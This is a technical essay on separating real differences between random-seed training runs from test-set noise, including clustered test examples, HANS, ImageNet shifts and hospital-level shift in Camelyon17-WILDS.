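Suppose the mean per-example variance is 0.10 and the real standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, a variance of 0.000025. With 2,000 test examples, chance adds a variance of 0.10/2,000 = 0.00005. One third of the total variance is then real, and it takes about 73 runs for the excess over chance to be two standard errors above zero. With 20,000 examples, chance adds only 0.000005, five sixths of the total is real, and about 13 runs are enough. Even with an unlimited test set, it would take nine runs. These run counts are based on the expected excess, so about half of experiments with that many runs would fall short of two standard errors.

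Labelling more examples is often cheaper than training 60 more models. More runs also cannot remove every error, because the estimator is right on average over test sets, but any single test set may contain examples on which the runs differ unusually much or little. The formula does not apply when examples come in related groups.

When researchers use a handful of runs to plan how many they need, the answer is uncertain. Ginjala and colleagues calculated that detecting a certain difference in how speech recognisers treat accents would take 94 seeds per system. They estimated the spread from six runs, and the required number of seeds grows with the square of the spread, so the true number could be anywhere from about 35 to over 500. They warn that 94 should be read as "more than anyone will train".

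Converting scores to pass or fail increases the number of runs needed to detect a difference. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments, about ten seeds for each kind of agent would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in the share of maps solved. Detecting the same gap in the share of runs that "acquired" the task would take about a hundred, because 76% of the variance in that pass-or-fail result came from the randomness of evaluation.

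### Results on familiar data

Jordan applied the estimator to CIFAR-10 and to two sizes of BERT. He fine-tuned each size 1,000 times on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Recipe | Observed spread | Real spread | Real share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 points | 0.52 points | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 points | 0.033 points | 5% |
| BERT-base on MRPC | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
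| BERT-large on MRPC | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

Training for 64 passes instead of four cut the variance from real differences between runs by a factor of 248, but cut the variance from chance by a factor of only about 2.3. The remaining real spread is only 0.033 points, but with 60,000 runs the estimate is about eight standard errors above zero. A run's expected lead on new images is its test-set lead multiplied by the real share of the total variance, so a fully trained run that scores 0.5 points above average on the test set should be only about 0.025 points better than average on new images.

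The real spread between runs can change a lot while the observed spread changes little. Jordan raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.5 to 1.0. The observed spread on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated real variance between runs rose fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that does not produce significant real variance.

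Runs can have real differences even before they learn anything. The untrained CIFAR-10 networks' scores had a standard deviation of 1.87 points, far above the binomial limit of 0.3.

The two BERT models had almost the same amount of chance variation, about 0.8 points each, so nearly all of the larger model's extra spread was real. For BERT-base, the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above zero, so even after 1,000 runs, its real spread could be anything from zero to about 0.3 points.

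These results bear on the old practice of fine-tuning a model many times and keeping the run with the best validation score. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four tasks, varying only the data order and the initial weights of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's parameters. The best of their 625 runs on MRPC scored 91.4 on the validation data, against 90.7 and 88.0 in earlier reports on the same model. That score is partly luck, since it is the highest of 625 scores on about 400 examples. But Jordan's estimate suggests that choosing among BERT-large runs also finds better models. With BERT-base, the top 15% of runs on the validation data beat the average on the test data by only 0.09 points.

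Choosing a run may mostly mean avoiding failures. Dodge and colleagues found that on the three smaller tasks, including MRPC, some runs diverged and scored about as well as always giving the most common answer. Jordan's BERT-large scores differed by more than 15 points. A large standard deviation does not show that typical runs differ much, because a few failures can produce one. If 98% of runs were identical and the other 2% scored 15 points lower, the real standard deviation would be 2.1 points.

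### ImageNet and its shifted versions

Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and tested them on five image collections.

| Test set | Contents | Real spread |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Photographs like the training data | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual settings | 0.179 points |
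| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 0.257 points |

The larger values on the last three sets are well established. With 1,000 runs, a real spread of 0.18 points would be hard to distinguish from zero only if chance produced a spread of at least 0.57 points. All three sets have more than about 7,700 images, so even the binomial limit is below 0.57 points. The two smallest estimates are less certain. On the validation set, an estimated 8% of the observed variance is real, which puts the excess just under two standard errors above zero.

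The proven differences are also small. Jordan calculates that a group of 50 runs would typically include two whose true accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch differs by more than one point. Few people choosing a model would care about the seed for a difference that small. Real differences can be much larger. D'Amour and colleagues found a 2.4-point spread on pixelated photographs, almost all of it real, which is about nine times the real spread on ImageNet-Sketch.

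The real share of variance can also be used to correct the correlations between test sets for noise. The correction divides the R² between two sets by the product of their real shares. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R had an R² of 0.14, and every other pair was below 0.01. If half the variance were real on both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, their true accuracies would have an R² of 0.56. With the same real shares, the R² between ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet would rise from 0.001 to only 0.004.

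Why shift increases the real differences is an open question, but a simple model suggests one mechanism. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, analysed logistic regression, which gives each input feature a weight and classifies by the weighted sum. Suppose the training inputs do not vary in some directions, as when every photograph was taken by day. Each training step changes the weights by a combination of training inputs, so it cannot change them in the missing directions. The final weights are

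$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \operatorname{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}} w_{\text{init}}.$$

The training data determine the first term, so it is the same for every run. The second term is the part of the initial weights that lies outside the span of the training inputs, and training doesn't change it. Runs with different initial weights therefore make the same predictions on inputs within that span but can differ on inputs outside it.

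This suggests distinguishing two kinds of shift. In an in-support shift, the training distribution could reasonably have produced every shifted input, though perhaps less often. An out-of-support shift includes inputs that the training distribution could not have produced, such as night photographs for a model trained on daytime ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this distinction to predict when pretraining on other data helps. Across 55 pretrained models, the largest gain over the usual trend on ImageNet-V2 was 1.8 points, while some models gained much more on ImageNet-Sketch. Jordan applied the distinction to random seeds, noting that the real variance between runs was 13 times as large on ImageNet-Sketch as on ImageNet-V2.

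The comparison fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because ImageNet-Sketch is also a harder test than ImageNet-V2, and difficulty alone might make runs differ more. Ginjala and colleagues tried to separate the effects of difficulty and distribution shift in speech recognition by dividing the standard deviation between seeds by the average error rate. This ratio was 1.1% on easy recordings of the familiar kind, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty seems to explain part of the increase, and distribution shift most of it.

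The theory also cannot be literally true of large networks. In logistic regression, runs that start from the same weights reach the same solution, whatever the order of the data. But the six speech recognisers started from identical weights and still differed widely on Common Voice. A looser version of the theory is still consistent with this result. In that version, the training data leave some behaviour undetermined, and any source of randomness can determine it.

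### Certified robustness

Real differences can be far larger for other properties of a network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* examines ten runs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten on photographs of Mars that may show frost. For each run, a program tried to certify 100 images against pixel changes up to a fixed size.

On MNIST, the share of images with a proof had a standard deviation of 20.5 to 28.9 points between runs, depending on the size of the permitted change. For the Mars images, it was 4.9 to 11.8 points. Binomial noise with 100 images has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so almost all of the variation on MNIST comes from real differences between runs.

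This is partly because certified robustness falls steeply near the permitted change used in the test. As the permitted change grew from 0.006 to 0.008, the average share of MNIST images with a proof of robustness fell from 82% to 22%. At that rate, runs whose tolerance differed by only 0.001 would differ by about 30 percentage points in certified robustness.

The split-half results are harder to interpret. The paper's text gives correlations of 96.3% for MNIST and 45.5% for Mars, while its detailed results range from 96.6% to 98.9% for MNIST and from 31.1% to 83.4% for Mars. It concludes that lucky seeds carry over poorly on the Mars images. But each half contained only 50 images, and a correlation of 45.5% between such halves implies that about 63% of the variance between runs on all 100 images is real. With ten runs, the 95% interval for that correlation is about −24% to 84%, which is too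 wide to show whether lucky seeds carry over.

The 29-point spread in certified robustness doesn't show how much accuracy varies between runs on sketches or at a new hospital. Certified robustness measures how often a program can prove that no small change to a known image would change the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A run can also score lower because the program reached its five-minute limit before finding a proof.

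### Adjusting for in-distribution accuracy

Studies of distribution shift often compare runs with "equal" in-distribution accuracy, which usually means similar test scores, but runs with the same score can still differ in true accuracy. Suppose the true in-distribution accuracy of a recipe's runs has a standard deviation of 1 point, and test-set noise adds a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Among runs with the same score, true accuracy still has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Conversely, Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 runs had visibly different scores but almost the same true accuracy.

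A researcher can also make scores equal by design. In the certified-robustness experiments, training stopped once a run reached 99.4% test accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. That rule partly explains the small spread in accuracy, 0.06 and 0.20 points.

Small differences between runs on in-distribution data can carry over to shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for thousands of models, on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. Across 219 models, the line for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 had an R² of 0.996. If runs of one recipe followed such a line, some of the spread in their shifted accuracy would come from some runs being better on both kinds of data.

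Across Jordan's 1,000 runs, accuracies on the same two test sets had an R² below 0.01. This is consistent with the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found, because their models covered a wide range of accuracies, while Jordan's runs barely differed in accuracy on familiar photographs. Even if the runs' true accuracies on the two sets had been perfectly correlated, noise would have limited the R² to about 0.006.

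To remove the part of the shifted spread that in-distribution differences would produce, one can use the covariance $C$ between runs' in-distribution scores and their shifted scores. The two tests contain different examples, so chance errors on them do not inflate $C$. The remaining real variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{shifted}} - \frac{C^2}{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{in-dist}}},$$

where both variances come from Jordan's estimator. Suppose in-distribution scores have an observed spread of 1 point and a real spread of 0.6, the shifted set has a real spread of 3 points, and $C$ is 1.08 squared points. The slope between true accuracies is 1.08/0.36 = 3, so in-distribution differences produce a shifted spread of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points. Subtracting the variances, 9 − 3.24, leaves a real spread of 2.4 points. An ordinary regression on the noisy scores would find a slope of only 1.08 and leave 2.8 points,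 because noise in the in-distribution score flattens the line.

When the in-distribution variance is close to zero, dividing by it gives unstable results. It is then better to assume a high slope and calculate the most that in-distribution differences could explain. For Jordan's ImageNet runs, a slope of 2 would turn the in-distribution spread of 0.034 points into 0.068 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which would account for about 7% of the real variance between runs there.

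Ginjala and colleagues used regression to check whether a run's unequal performance across groups of speakers just reflected its overall error rate on the same test. For accents it largely did, since only 4% of the variance between seeds remained after the adjustment, but for differences between ethnic groups 81% remained. In-distribution accuracy cannot explain the 8.57-point range on Common Voice. Error there would have to change by more than 200 points for each point of in-distribution error, and the seed that did best in distribution did worst on Common Voice. When they repeated the experiment with three seeds of a model whose decoder was four times as large, error rates varied by 0.06 points in distribution and by 2.66 points on Common Voice.

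## When test examples rise and fall together

Jordan's estimator requires test examples drawn independently from a distribution. Many shifted test sets don't meet this requirement because their makers produced examples in batches, such as a thousand sentences from one template, ten questions about one passage, or many slides from one hospital. Each batch is a cluster, a group of examples with a common origin whose outcomes tend to move together.

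Outcomes on different test examples can rise and fall together because runs differ in a general tendency, such as how much the model relies on an object's texture. This tendency affects the outcomes on many examples at once. A run with the better tendency would also do better on new examples, so the difference between runs is real.

Outcomes can also move together because the test set contains near-copies of a few cases. Suppose a test of 1,000 images consists of 20 photographs, each cropped in 50 slightly different ways, and every run has an 80% chance of recognising any given photograph. A run that recognises a photograph gets all 50 crops right, so the scores have a standard deviation of 8.9 points, compared with 1.3 points if errors on the 1,000 images were independent. Jordan's estimator would therefore count nearly all of the spread as real, even though the runs would be equally good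 on fresh photographs. Splitting the test set in half at random would not reveal the problem, because crops of the same photograph would land in both halves and lucky runs would do well on both.

### A hundred runs on one sentence pattern

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test that detects shortcuts in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This fails on subject-object swaps, because "the senators mentioned the artist" does not imply "the artist mentioned the senators". HANS has 30 sentence patterns, and the shortcuts give the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. A program made 1,000 examples of each pattern by filling in different nouns and verbs. The paper's BERT model, trained on MNLI, scored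 0% on the swaps.

That score depended heavily on the seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifying layer. Their accuracy on MNLI ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On the swaps it ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

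The size of the test set cannot explain that range. For 1,000 examples at 19% accuracy, the binomial baseline is 1.2 points, and it is at most 1.6 points at any accuracy. With 100 runs, chance would produce a gap of about 6 to 8 points between best and worst. For the 9,815 MNLI examples, the baseline is 0.37 points and chance would produce a gap of about 1.8 points, so the observed gap of 1.2 points could be luck.

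However, the result is narrow because all 1,000 swap examples have the same grammar and differ only in their words. They show that the runs learned very different responses to one grammatical pattern, but not that the runs differ by 66 points in their understanding of English. Another 10,000 swaps would not help to show that.

### Splitting the variance of a score

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, looked for similar behaviour on other tests of sentence inference. They trained eight models with ten seeds each and scored them on three standard test sets and 12 analysis sets that target particular weaknesses. They split the variance of the scores into the same two parts as Jordan's derivation. The single-example term is the independent-errors variance, and the between-example term comes from the covariances between different examples.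 The table gives the square root of each quantity for BERT-base, in percentage points.

| Test set | Total spread | Single-example term | Between-example term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (standard) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 (negative) |
| MNLI (standard) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Reasoning about quantities, natural text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| MNLI with a distracting phrase added | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
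| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Reasoning about quantities, synthetic text | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |
| Numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

The terms add up only after squaring. On HANS, the total variance is 2.28 squared points, and the single-example term accounts for 0.01 of it. On MNLI, the between-example term accounts for about 44% of the variance, but ten runs are too few to establish a share of that size, which would take about 43 runs by the rule in the previous section.

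To compare test sets of different sizes, Zhou and colleagues divided each standard deviation by the one on MNLI and multiplied the result by the square root of the ratio of test-set sizes. The largest value was 27, for the large version of RoBERTa on the numerical test. RoBERTa is built like BERT but was trained on ten times as much text. The value is a ratio of standard deviations, although their introduction calls it a ratio of variances. The corresponding ratio of variances is about 750.

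The size adjustment is correct only if examples behave independently, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. A larger test set reduces chance variation but not real differences between runs. HANS has 30,000 examples, three times as many as MNLI, so the adjustment raises its figure for BERT-base from 6 to 11. The unadjusted 6 is the better comparison because almost all of the HANS spread comes from the between-example term.

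Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to report both terms. They interpret the single-example term as a measure of how stable a model's prediction is on one example, and a large between-example term as a sign that the model processes many test examples similarly. They think the instability comes mostly from the analysis sets, whose examples are too similar, and they prefer sets with low covariance for evaluation.

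Low covariance can also mean that all the runs failed in the same way, rather than that the test set is diverse. This happened with ESIM, an older model. Its standard deviation on HANS was only 0.15 points, a tenth of BERT-base's, but its average score was 49.9%, which is what a model gets by answering yes to everything.

### Is the covariance a fault of the test or a fact about the runs?

The average covariance between different examples equals the real run variance, by the identity behind Jordan's estimator. Multiplying Zhou and colleagues' between-example term by $n/(n-1)$ therefore gives Jordan's estimate. Zhou and colleagues treat this covariance as a property of the dataset, while Jordan treats it as a property of the runs.

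Some of the evidence suggests that these correlations come from the dataset. The table includes two test sets on reasoning about quantities. The between-example term is 0.31 points on the one taken from natural sources and 3.45 points on the one built from rules. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS examples, the strong correlations formed blocks that matched the templates used to generate the examples.

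Other evidence suggests that the runs themselves differ. The distracting-phrase test adds a phrase such as "and true is true" to thousands of sentence pairs from MNLI. The sentences are as diverse as MNLI's own, but the between-example term is 0.88 points, compared with 0.16 for MNLI, so runs must differ in how they react to the phrase. The differences also remained when Zhou and colleagues used 80% of an analysis set to choose each run's best checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) and tested it on the rest. On HANS, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.51 points with this selection and 1.57 with ordinary selection on MNLI.

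The two readings fit together once one says which population the test examples represent. Suppose the test has $K$ clusters of $m$ examples each, so that $n = Km$. A run's accuracy on a cluster can differ from the recipe's average for two reasons: the run may be better in general, or it may be better on that cluster in particular. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance between runs in general accuracy, $\tau^2$ for the variance specific to a cluster, and $v$ for the mean per-example variance. On average, two examples from different clusters have covariance $\sigma^2$, and two from the same cluster have covariance $\sigma^2+\tau^2$. Adding up all the pairs gives

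$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})] = \sigma^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{v-\sigma^2-\tau^2}{n}.$$

More examples of any kind reduce the last term. Only more clusters reduce $\tau^2/K$, and nothing about the test set reduces $\sigma^2$.

If the population is every sentence that the 30 HANS templates can produce, both $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2/K$ measure real differences between runs. A run that has mastered a template would keep its lead on new sentences from it, so Jordan's estimator correctly includes that lead. But the templates are themselves a sample if the population is the grammatical constructions of English. In that case, $\tau^2/K$ reflects luck in the choice of templates, and only $\sigma^2$ measures real differences. The more diverse test sets that Zhou and colleagues recommend would reduce this luck but leave the general differences between runs unchanged.

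### Effective sample size

The cost of clustering is easiest to see for a single run. Let $s^2$ be the variance of one outcome, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two examples from the same cluster. Summing over all pairs gives $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(m-1)$ within-cluster covariances of $\rho s^2$. Dividing by $n^2$, the variance of the run's score over fresh test sets is

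$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the amount by which clustering multiplies the variance. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give the same variance. The table shows both for a test with 1,000 examples in 50 clusters of 20.

| Correlation within clusters | Design effect | Effective sample size |
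|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 513 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 |

Even a weak correlation within clusters can substantially reduce the effective sample size when the clusters are large. Adding examples to existing clusters brings diminishing returns, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $K/\rho$. With $K = 50$ clusters and a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, that limit is about 167, however many examples each cluster contains.

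*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of data-analysis agents, gives a sense of realistic values. It has 68 long tasks with 2,225 requests in total. Later requests build on earlier results, so one early mistake can spoil many later answers. GPT-5.4 scored 43.5%, with a 95% interval of 36.1% to 50.9% from resampling whole tasks. That corresponds to a standard error of 3.8 points, while 2,225 independent requests would give 1.05. The design effect is therefore about 13, and the effective sample size about 170. These figures are approximate because the score gives every task equal weight and the tasks differ in length.

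Repeating an evaluation does not reveal this uncertainty. When Xu and colleagues evaluated GPT-5.4 three times on the same tasks, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.81 points.

Clusters of test examples matter for one run's score even if they differ only in difficulty, but difficulty that affects two runs equally cancels out when the runs are compared. A comparison therefore depends on the correlation between examples' differences in outcome, where the difference is 1 if only run A is right, −1 if only run B is right, and 0 if the runs agree. The two correlations can be very different. In HANS, none of the 100 BERT runs got more than 4% of the misleading passive sentences right, so these examples form a very distinct cluster within each run's results but contribute almost nothing to the differences between runs.

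### Resampling clusters and cluster-robust variance

The ordinary bootstrap draws single examples, which breaks up the clusters and gives intervals that are too narrow. The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters with replacement and keeps all the examples in each. If a test has 50 passages with 20 questions each, every resample contains 50 passages, some repeated, each with all 20 of its questions.

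The cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of clusters. *LongDS-Bench* has only three sports tasks, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 31.9%, with a 95% interval of 0% to 64.3%. With three tasks, one resample in 27 contains only the worst task, and another one in 27 contains only the best. Both shares exceed 2.5%, so the interval runs from the worst task's score to the best one's. It gives no information about tasks that would score outside that range.

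A formula can replace the resampling. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 language models on long documents. In two of the benchmark's nine components, several questions share a document, and for those they used the cluster-robust variance:

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\sum_{i\in k}(x_i-\bar x)\Big)^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on question $i$ and $\bar x$ is the average. The formula adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster and then squares the sum. If the scores in a cluster are all high or all low, the deviations accumulate and the variance grows, whereas the deviations of unrelated scores mostly cancel.

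Suppose a run answers four questions about each of five passages and gets 4, 4, 3, 1 and 2 right, for an average of 70%, or 2.8 per passage. The deviations from 2.8 are 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, −1.8 and −0.8, and their squares add up to 6.8. Dividing by 20² and multiplying by 5/4 gives a variance of 0.021, or a standard error of 14.6 points. The usual formula for 20 independent questions gives 10.2 points. To compare two runs, $x_i$ is replaced by the difference between their outcomes.

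Cluster-robust intervals can still be too narrow on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with up to 100 clustered questions, and neither the ordinary nor the cluster-robust interval contained the true accuracy often enough. Only the interval from a Bayesian method that models the clusters contained it often enough. The method gives each cluster its own accuracy, which varies around the run's overall accuracy $\theta$ according to a Beta distribution with parameters $d\theta$ and $d(1-\theta)$. The number $d$ controls how similar the clusters are, and two questions from the same cluster have a correlation of $1/(1+d)$. The method estimates $\theta$ and $d$ together, so uncertainty about the strength of the clustering widens the interval for the accuracy. The simulated data came from the model this method assumes, which favours it.

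Test examples can often be clustered at several levels, and the right level depends on the claim. HANS examples fall into 30 sentence patterns, but *Right for the Wrong Reasons* divides them further into 114 categories by the word each sentence is built around, such as "believed" or "assumed". The 114 categories can serve as clusters for a claim about new words in the same patterns. A claim about new patterns requires clustering by the 30 patterns, because resampling the finer categories would keep nearly every pattern in every resample.

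### Estimating real variance from different clusters

These tools correct the uncertainty of a score or of a difference between scores. The real variance between runs needs a separate correction. On clustered data, Jordan's estimator gives on average

$$\sigma^2 + \tau^2\,\frac{m-1}{n-1},$$

because a share $(m-1)/(n-1)$ of all pairs come from the same cluster. The remedy is to leave those pairs out and average the covariance only over pairs from different clusters. This correction is a consequence of Jordan's identity, worked out from it directly and not taken from a published method.

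There is no need to go through the pairs one by one. The variance of a run's total number of right answers includes every pair, and the variance of its number of right answers within one cluster includes only the pairs inside that cluster. Subtracting the within-cluster variances from the total leaves the pairs that are wanted. If $S_k$ is a run's number of right answers in cluster $k$, and $m_k$ is the size of that cluster, then

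$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{cross}} = \frac{n^2\operatorname{Var}_h(\text{score}) - \sum_k \operatorname{Var}_h(S_k)}{n^2-\sum_k m_k^2}.$$

When all clusters are the same size, this simplifies to

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{cross}} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}_h(\text{score}) - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{Var}_h(a_k)\right),$$

where $a_k$ is a run's accuracy on cluster $k$. This is Jordan's estimator with each cluster treated as a single example. It requires that the clusters are independent draws from the population of interest, but the examples within a cluster can be related in any way. As before, the variances should use a divisor of $R-1$.

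The correction can be large. Suppose a test has 20 templates with 50 examples each. Suppose also that runs have a real spread of 2 points in general accuracy and a further 15 points specific to each template. Jordan's estimator would give a spread of about 3.9 points on average, and the cross-cluster version would give 2.

The published HANS results provide a real example. In five of the patterns, each with 1,000 sentence pairs, the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation for each pattern and for all five together.

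| Pattern | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | 1% | 1 point |
| All five together | 28% | 12 points |

The variance of the combined score is 0.12² = 0.0144. The variances of the five patterns add up to 0.1035, and dividing by 25 gives 0.0041. The difference is 0.0103, and multiplying it by 5/4 gives 0.0128, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points. Because the published figures are rounded, the standard deviation could be from about 10.5 to 12 points.

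Without the passives, accuracies on two different patterns have an average correlation of about 0.8 across runs. A run that handles swaps well usually handles prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions well too, so the habit that varies between runs is broader than one template. Most of the spread between runs therefore remains. If the runs had learned each pattern separately, the estimate of that spread would be near zero.

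Training experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* suggest the same thing. When the training data included examples of most HANS patterns but no swaps, BERT got every swap right. It had learned from the other patterns not to rely on matching words. In a similar experiment that left out the misleading passives, BERT got none of those passives right. The two results are not quite comparable, because the second training set still contained passive sentences for which the answer was yes, and BERT may have learned to answer yes to all passives.

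Five patterns are still a very small sample of English grammar, and leaving out just the passives raises the estimate from 11 points to about 15. The same designers chose all five to catch the same shortcut, so the estimate applies at most to constructions where a model could use that shortcut. No such estimate is possible for the swap examples alone, because they form a single cluster and the estimate requires pairs from different clusters.

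### When nobody has labelled the clusters

Many test sets come without cluster labels, but the way they were made often provides clues to the clusters. Examples may share a source document, a speaker, a patient, a date or a block of consecutive file numbers. HANS lists its examples template by template, so the blocks were easy to see in Zhou and colleagues' plot. If a program generated the text, its code shows exactly what the clusters are.

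If no such record exists, one can group examples by similar content, for instance by searching for near-identical images or for sentences that differ in only a few words. Zhou and colleagues show two examples from a reading test that have the same passage and question and differ only in the wording of one misleading sentence at the end. Comparing the texts would be enough to put them in one cluster.

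Forming clusters from the runs' own right and wrong answers is risky. A general habit also makes examples succeed and fail together, so grouping examples by their correlations and leaving out the pairs within each group would remove real differences between runs along with the near-copies. With few runs, the groups may also be accidental. Zhou and colleagues report the pair of HANS examples with the largest covariance for BERT, 0.278, and suggest that similar grammar and vocabulary explain it. But 0.278 is the maximum possible with ten runs, and it occurs whenever five runs get both examples right and the other five get both wrong. If half the runs get each of two unrelated examples right, there is a 1 in 252 chance that the same runs get both right, and HANS contains about 450 million pairs. The two examples also come from different templates and have opposite correct answers. The blocks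 in the plot are much better evidence of clustering than this pair.

When several groupings seem reasonable, one can calculate the cross-cluster estimate for each, from fine to coarse. If the estimate barely changes, the choice of grouping does not matter. If it keeps falling as the groups get larger, much of the variance that looks real is specific to narrow kinds of example, and a single figure would be misleading.

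A second test set from independent sources avoids the need for labels. For example, two teams could each write questions on the same subject using different documents. The covariance across runs between scores on the two sets depends only on pairs with one example from each set, so near-copies within either set cannot inflate it. If both sets represent the same population, this covariance estimates the real variance between runs.

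## When there are only a few shifted domains

Hospitals, cameras and drawing styles are also clusters, usually the largest in a shifted test set, and many test sets contain only one such cluster. Labelling more examples from the same hospital makes the estimate of a run's accuracy there more precise, but it does not show how accurate the run would be at another hospital.

### Run effects and run-by-domain effects

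Suppose several runs of one recipe each classify examples from several shifted domains. The score of run $r$ on domain $d$ has five parts:

$$y_{rd} = \mu + \alpha_r + \beta_d + \gamma_{rd} + \varepsilon_{rd}.$$

The mean $\mu$ is the recipe's average accuracy over runs and domains. The run effect $\alpha_r$ is the part of run $r$'s advantage that is the same on every domain, and the domain effect $\beta_d$ is how much easier domain $d$ is than average for every run. The run-by-domain effect $\gamma_{rd}$ is the extra advantage run $r$ has on domain $d$ in particular. For example, a run might be unusually accurate on one hospital's stain but average elsewhere. The last term, $\varepsilon_{rd}$, is the noise from which examples happen to be in the test set, and it shrinks as the test set grows.

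Let $\sigma_R^2$ be the variance of the run effects and $\sigma_{RD}^2$ the variance of the run-by-domain effects. On a single domain, the domain effect raises or lowers every run equally, so the variance between runs is

$$\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_{RD}^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

An unlimited test set removes the last term. Data from one domain cannot separate the other two, because every way of dividing their total fits the data equally well. Jordan's estimator, applied to one hospital, estimates their sum.

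The division matters to anyone choosing a run. The two invented recipes below would look identical at one hospital, however many patients it tested.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of run effects | 6 points | 2 points |
| Spread of run-by-domain effects | 2 points | 6 points |
| Spread at one hospital | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| Spread of averages over four hospitals | 6.1 points | 3.6 points |
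| Expected lead at a new hospital of a run that leads by 10 points at the first | 9 points | 1 point |

The last row multiplies the 10-point lead by $\sigma_R^2/(\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{RD}^2)$, the share of the real variance that belongs to the run effect.

Separating the two effects requires a second domain. The run effect is the only source of variation that a run's scores on two domains share, so the covariance of those scores across runs estimates $\sigma_R^2$. If three runs score 80, 70 and 60 at one hospital and 74, 64 and 54 at another, the covariance is 100 squared points, which gives the run effect a standard deviation of 10 points. If they score 59, 74 and 59 at the second hospital instead, the covariance is zero. With more than two domains, averaging the covariance over all pairs gives the cross-cluster estimator, with each domain as a cluster. Its formula contains the factor $K/(K-1)$,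 so it is undefined for a single domain.

### A tumour detector at a new hospital

The Camelyon17-WILDS test has this difficulty. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, built it from 50 microscope slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The slides are cut into small square patches, and the task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour, which is true of half the patches in each part of the data.

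Three hospitals supply the training data. A fourth supplies the validation data, used for choices such as when to stop training, and the fifth supplies the test data. Koh and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in random seed.

| Where tested | Slides | Patches | Mean accuracy | Spread between runs | Binomial baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 30 | 33,560 | 93.2% | 5.2 points | 0.14 points |
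| Validation hospital | 10 | 34,904 | 84.9% | 3.1 points | 0.19 points |
| Test hospital | 10 | 85,054 | 70.3% | 6.4 points | 0.16 points |

The spread at the test hospital is about 40 times the binomial baseline. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of its size, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 11.7 points, but independent patches could not have produced a spread this large.

The spread of 6.4 points at the test hospital may partly reflect differences the runs already had on familiar data, where their spread was 5.2 points. If those differences carried over in full, they would account for about two thirds of the variance at the test hospital. Finding the actual share would require the covariance between the runs' scores on the two sets.

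The stopping rule affects the comparison between hospitals. For each run, Koh and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored best at the validation hospital. This narrows the spread between runs at that hospital. Runs could also stop after different amounts of training, which may widen the spread at the other hospitals.

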